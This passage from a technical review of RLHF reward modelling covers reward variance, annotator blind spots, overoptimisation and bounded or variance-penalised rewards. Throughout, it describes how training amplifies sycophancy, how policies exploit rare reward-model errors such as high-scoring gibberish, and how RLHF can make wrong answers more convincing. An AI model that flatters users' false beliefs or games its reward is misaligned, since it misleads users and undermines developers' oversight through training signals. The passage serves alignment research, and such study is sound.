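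Another experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't increase to match.

A reward model could produce high reward variance without representing preference strength faithfully, for example by exaggerating every difference in tone. If the answers to a prompt differ only trivially, a faithful reward model should give them small reward gaps, and slow learning on that prompt is appropriate. Slow learning is a problem when the gaps are small even though the differences matter.

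Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises the variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this didn't change the pattern. They suggest that when variance is low, noise dominates the gradient estimates, and scaling up the scores amplifies the noise too. GRPO's division has a similar weakness. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error of its gradient estimates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. As an alternative, Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models with larger margins, as Llama 2 did.

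### Evidence that training trades prompts against each other

In Whitfill and Slocum's DPO run, loss rose on 27 of 100 held-out comparisons, which they offer as evidence that real training makes trade-offs between prompts. In standard DPO, the policy starts identical to the model it is compared with, so every gap starts at 0. A higher loss at the end therefore means the gap has become negative, meaning that training made the rejected answer more likely relative to the chosen one on those 27 prompts.

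Some prompts therefore got worse while the average improved, which fits the idea that shared weights force compromises. But 27% is also an ordinary error rate on held-out pairs. Plain DPO had an accuracy of 71% in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, which is an error rate of 29%. The policy may have generalised badly to prompts it hadn't trained on, or some of the labels may have been wrong. Neither would mean that improving the other prompts required making these ones worse. To show a real conflict, researchers could train on the affected comparisons alone and check whether fixing them made other prompts worse.

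The figure also doesn't show how much the 27 prompts mattered, or whether training with preference strength would have sacrificed prompts that mattered less. Whitfill and Slocum's simulation with known rewards provides some evidence on the second question. They sorted 1,000 held-out comparisons by the size of the true reward gap. Their cardinal version of DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO on small gaps and better on medium gaps, with the clearest advantage on the largest.

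## What a wrong reward gap teaches the policy

In Whitfill and Slocum's simulation, the labels contained the true reward differences. A reward model trained on binary choices has to infer those differences from how often people choose each answer, so the reward gaps it learns are largest where the difference between answers is easy to see. The policy then improves most on the faults that annotators notice reliably, even when other faults matter more.

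### Visible faults and important ones

Suppose 99% of annotators reject an answer with an obvious typo, which gives a reward gap of 4.6. On another prompt, about a drug dose, one annotator in five knows the right dose and picks the correct answer, and the others pick at random. The correct answer wins 60% of the time, which gives a gap of 0.41. If β is 1 and the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy avoids the typo 99% of the time but the wrong dose only 60% of the time. When the KL budget is tight, the typo prompt uses nearly 130 times as much divergence as the dose prompt, because each prompt's share grows with the square of its gap.

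The gap can also have the wrong sign. If the wrong answer is longer and tidier, and the annotators who don't know the correct dose pick it 70% of the time, the correct answer wins only 44% of comparisons. The policy then learns to recommend the wrong dose more often. Hiring more annotators with the same knowledge would give a more precise estimate of the same wrong gap.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimated how much each of ten types of error lowers the overall score people give an answer. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. People may have overlooked these errors, or noticed them and not minded much. The paper also suggests that annotators may form a first impression of an answer that affects how they judge each kind of error.

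Training can worsen this by making answers seem better. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Prasann Singhal and colleagues, which found that longer answers can account for much of RLHF's apparent improvement, and a 2025 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF made incorrect answers more convincing. Whitfill and Slocum's tests weakly support the same idea, since training on binary choices did better on style and training on payments on substance.

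One possible remedy is to learn how reliable annotators are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) jointly fits the rewards and a model of annotators' expertise, which can vary with the context. If such a model correctly estimated that four-fifths of annotators were guessing about the dose, it could infer a large gap from a 60% win rate. But the same win rate could come from experts who find the two answers almost equally good, so the model needs other evidence of who is guessing.

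### When training increases sycophancy

Agreement with the user is another feature annotators can easily see. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and define sycophancy as the share of answers that endorse that belief.

Let p be this share in the starting model. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

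(average of e^(r/β) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/β) over correcting answers)

Agreement increases exactly when this ratio is above 1. When β is large, so that training is weak, the change depends only on the average rewards:

change in agreement ≈ p · (1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

For example, if the starting model agrees with a mistake 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average and β is 5, training raises agreement by about 2 percentage points. If the starting model almost never agrees with a particular mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training hardly changes its behaviour.

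If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward difference equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that this average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because the few comparisons they are almost certain to lose can have very large negative log-odds.

Suppose 90% of agreeing answers endorse a harmless mistake and beat a correction 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85. The other 10% endorse something dangerous and win only once in 10,000 comparisons, a gap of −9.21. Agreeing answers win 63% of comparisons overall, but their average score relative to corrections is

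0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 9.21 = −0.16

If the dangerous answers won once in 100 comparisons instead, the average would be +0.30. The sign of the average therefore depends on the difference between two very low win rates, which comparisons measure least accurately.

A negative average reliably protects against sycophancy only when training is weak, because the approximation doesn't hold for stronger training. In this example, agreement falls slightly if β is above about 26 and rises if β is lower. At β = 1, the odds of agreement roughly double. The policy nearly stops endorsing dangerous claims but endorses harmless mistakes more often. Shapira and colleagues also give an example of the opposite reversal, in which weak training increases agreement but strong training reduces it because a few corrections have extremely high scores.

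One experiment used questions from three datasets, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and AQuA. Some prompts suggested an answer ("I think the answer is..."), and others challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Results were similar for three reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

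Reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but the exceptions are common enough to matter. The instructions may have changed the style of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. One of their sample prompts includes a suggested answer to "What is your favorite color?", where there is no false belief to correct.

They then used best-of-n sampling with a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This result is partly guaranteed, because a reward model that favours agreement will usually select agreeing answers, but it shows that the measured difference also holds for answers from another model. A version of that model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model.

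The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio above, or zero if the ratio is below 1. In the example with β at 1, the penalty is 0.74, which returns agreement to its starting rate. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce.

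Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they suggest a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement could still rise on some prompts, including important ones. The method also requires a reliable way to detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They didn't train a policy with the correction, but they cite a 2024 study by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

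### When the reward model underestimates a rare harm

A reward model can rank all outcomes correctly and still give the wrong gamble a higher expected reward. Suppose a policy can respond to medication questions in two ways. Referring the user to a pharmacist is always worth 1. Stating a dose from memory is worth 2 nine times out of ten, but otherwise the dose is wrong and causes harm. The policy can't predict when the dose will be wrong.

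If the reward model has learned a value of −3 for the harmful answer, the average reward for answering from memory is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5

so this beats the referral. If the true value of the harm is −20, the average is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−20) = −0.2

and the referral is better by 1.2. The two responses are equally good when the harm is worth −8. With β at 0.5 and even starting odds, the learned value makes the policy answer from memory 73% of the time, while the true value would make it do so only 8% of the time.

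Binary choices are unlikely to show that the harm is worse than −8. On the Bradley–Terry scale, if the harmful answer has a value of −3, annotators pick it over the referral about once in 56 comparisons. At −8 they pick it about once in 8,100, and at −20 once in 1.3 billion. If annotators click the wrong answer once in a hundred comparisons, the best-fitting value is about −3.6 however bad the harm is.

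Exaggerating a harm also makes the policy worse. If the true value were −3 and the reward model had learned −20, the policy would nearly always refer users to a pharmacist, and each referral would lose 0.5 units on average. Underestimating the harm loses more than twice as much in this example.

### How optimisation finds the errors

In these cases the reward model is wrong about a whole class of answers. A policy can also exploit errors that are too rare to affect the reward model's measured accuracy. As training continues, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

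Suppose the true values of a policy's ordinary answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores them perfectly. But one answer in a thousand is gibberish that has a true value of −5 but scores 10. With best-of-n sampling, the chosen answer's true value averages 1.5 for 10 samples and 1.8 for 100. For 1,000 samples it drops to −2.0, because most sets of that size contain at least one gibberish answer.

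The size of the error matters more when the policy trains on the reward than when best-of-n sampling uses it to pick answers. At β = 1, gibberish would make up 93% of the best policy's answers if it scored 10, but only 8% if it scored 5. Best-of-n sampling would pick it about as often at either score. Methods that stretch scores towards the extremes, as the margin term did in Llama 2, could therefore make a rare error much more damaging to a trained policy.

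The KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in search of such answers. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence and later stalls or declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far the policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They assume that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to each prompt. For M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that no method can improve the average true reward by more than

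σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit has two parts:

- A policy that moves a distance K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it knows the true rewards.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the gain can't exceed the expected value of the best of these.

The limit is the same with or without Bradley–Terry noise in the labels. In both cases, Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that achieve a gain of the same order as the limit, though noise can lower the guaranteed gain when data are limited. Unlike perfectly consistent choices, noisy choices contain information about the size of differences between answers, but this doesn't raise the limit because finding good answers in this setting requires only a ranking.

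The result doesn't cover the trade-offs in the earlier examples, because the answers to every prompt come from the same distribution, so no prompt has more at stake than another. It also establishes a ceiling but doesn't show a decline. With p at 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, and that faster growth risks overoptimisation.

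Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, selected answers with best-of-n sampling and recorded the highest true reward for any n up to 8,192. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak as the data increased. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. Without noise, the results for two larger reward models favoured the square root more clearly. Aouad and colleagues used the true reward to find the peak, so a developer who can't observe the true reward might stop too early or too late.

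### Bounded rewards

Developers can also change the scores so that pushing one ever higher earns little extra reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. They want the policy to write what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. Comparing this aim with the exponential formula gives the reward

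u = ln σ(r − r(reference))

The quantity u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference. It rises almost as fast as the score for answers well below the reference and flattens out above it. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99.9% of the time and another 99% of the time. With β at 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01.

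Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward:

u = σ(r − r(reference))

This reward is bounded above and below. Raising a score from the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 4 points above to 5 adds only 0.01. In the gibberish example, with the reference at 0, gibberish would make up about 0.2% of the best policy's answers instead of 93%.

The lower bound has a cost, as the medication example shows when the referral is the reference.

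| Reward | Referral | From memory, harm −3 | From memory, harm −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.68 | −2.38 |
| Sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The log-sigmoid shrinks the reward for a better answer but keeps nearly the full penalty for a harmful one. Under it, answering from memory and giving the referral are almost tied if the reward model underestimates the harm, and the referral wins clearly if it doesn't. With the sigmoid, the policy answers from memory even if the reward model has correctly learned that the harm is worth −20. The average sigmoid reward is the predicted win rate against the reference, so one catastrophe counts about as much as one ordinary loss. A developer who had paid for graded labels or prices to measure serious harms would lose most of that information by using the sigmoid.

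In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the log-sigmoid produced higher win rates than raw scores at every KL divergence tested. The reference score for helpfulness was the starting model's 85th-percentile score on each prompt, and for harmlessness it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Policies trained on raw scores often formatted their answers as lists or told users to consult a doctor, psychologist or lawyer, and both were less common with the log-sigmoid. One of the two helpfulness tests counted an answer as a win if it passed the 85th percentile, which favours a method that uses that threshold in training. But the log-sigmoid also did better when a separate language model compared the answers directly.

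The log-sigmoid also changes how rewards for different qualities combine. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, so a large gap on one quality makes up for a failure on the other. If the log-sigmoid is applied to each score before adding, with β at 1, the balanced answer's odds rise by a factor of 1.8 relative to the uneven one's.

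Fu and colleagues compared several methods by training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's, adjusted for length, and how long the answers were.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running average and spread | 0.03% | 3,183 |
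| Clipped around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on raw scores ruined the policy, and training on the log-sigmoid left it slightly worse than the starting model, in contrast to Wang and colleagues' results. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make it hard for PPO's second network to predict the baseline. The log-sigmoid could cause the same problem because its negative values have no limit. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no such network, and this supports Fu and colleagues' explanation.

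The policy trained on rescaled scores did almost as well as the one trained on the sigmoid. Rescaling places each score by its position between the lowest and highest seen so far, so it doesn't flatten large gaps relative to small ones. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making rewards smaller relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Clipping may have failed because its limits rose with the running average, so higher scores still received larger rewards. A developer who wants to preserve information about serious harms could therefore try a stronger KL penalty before flattening the scores.

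### Subtracting the variance

A reward model that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer allows another defence, which is to reduce the reward where the spread is large. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, imagine an adversary who can replace the reward distribution with a worse one but pays β times the KL divergence between them. If the distribution is normal, the adversary's best choice reduces the reward to

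μ − s² / (2β)

Suppose the reward model can't distinguish a right dose from a wrong one, and assigns a 90% probability that the answer deserves 2 and a 10% probability that it deserves −3. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 2.25. At β = 1, the penalised reward is 0.375, so the referral scores higher even though the reward model underestimates the harm.

The formula can penalise too heavily when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and the other two at −1. With β at 0.2, the penalised reward is −4.2, far below the lowest of the ten scores. At a β of 0.001, the multiplier on the variance would be 500. Many developers therefore choose the multiplier separately from β.

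A separate multiplier on the variance causes a different problem, because comparisons don't determine the unit of the scores. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but quadruples the variances. If the penalty is 0.3 times the variance, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 1.7 and beats an answer with a certain score of 1.6. After the doubling, the first answer scores 2.8 and loses to the second, which scores 3.2. Hahami and colleagues' formula avoids this if developers double β as well.

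The penalty makes sense when the variance reflects what the reward model hasn't learned, because a high score is then more likely to be an error that the policy would exploit. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions to measure the variance. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the better answer's score was 3.8 for chat and 5.1 for safety. The gap between two answers' scores, which is what affects the policy, varied less, with an average variance of 2.4 for chat and 0.09 for reasoning. Low variance doesn't guarantee that a score is right, because models trained on the same data can share an error. If all ten overrate lists by a similar amount, the variance will be low and the penalty won't discourage lists.

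When the variance reflects disagreement between people, the penalty favours answers that nobody minds. In the college adviser example, mentioning the Pell Grant might be worth 10 to one student in five and −0.5 to the others. The average value is 1.6, so the adviser should mention it. But the variance is 17.6, and a multiplier of 0.5 reduces the reward to −7.2, below the 0 for leaving the grant out. The penalty removes the advice because a minority needs it so much. It would be easier to defend if the answer strongly harmed a minority instead, but the variance is the same either way.

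*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes reward models whose variance reflects ambiguity in human judgements and is used as a penalty during policy training. This penalty can count the same disagreement twice. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out, a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, so an answer that divides people has often lost part of its lead before the penalty is applied.

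It would be better to separate the sources of variance first. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes estimating one part from annotators who contradict themselves when the time, wording or order of a question changes, and another from consistent annotators who disagree with each other. Developers could then discount the variance caused by inconsistency without penalising answers because consistent annotators disagree about them, but they would have to ask annotators the same questions more than once.

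*Judging the Judges* (2026) replaces the penalty with a neutral reward. When two AI judges strongly disagree about an answer, it receives the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it. This is fairer than a penalty, but it prevents the policy from learning from the disputed answer. For example, if only one judge can recognise a dangerous dose, the policy gets no signal to avoid it.
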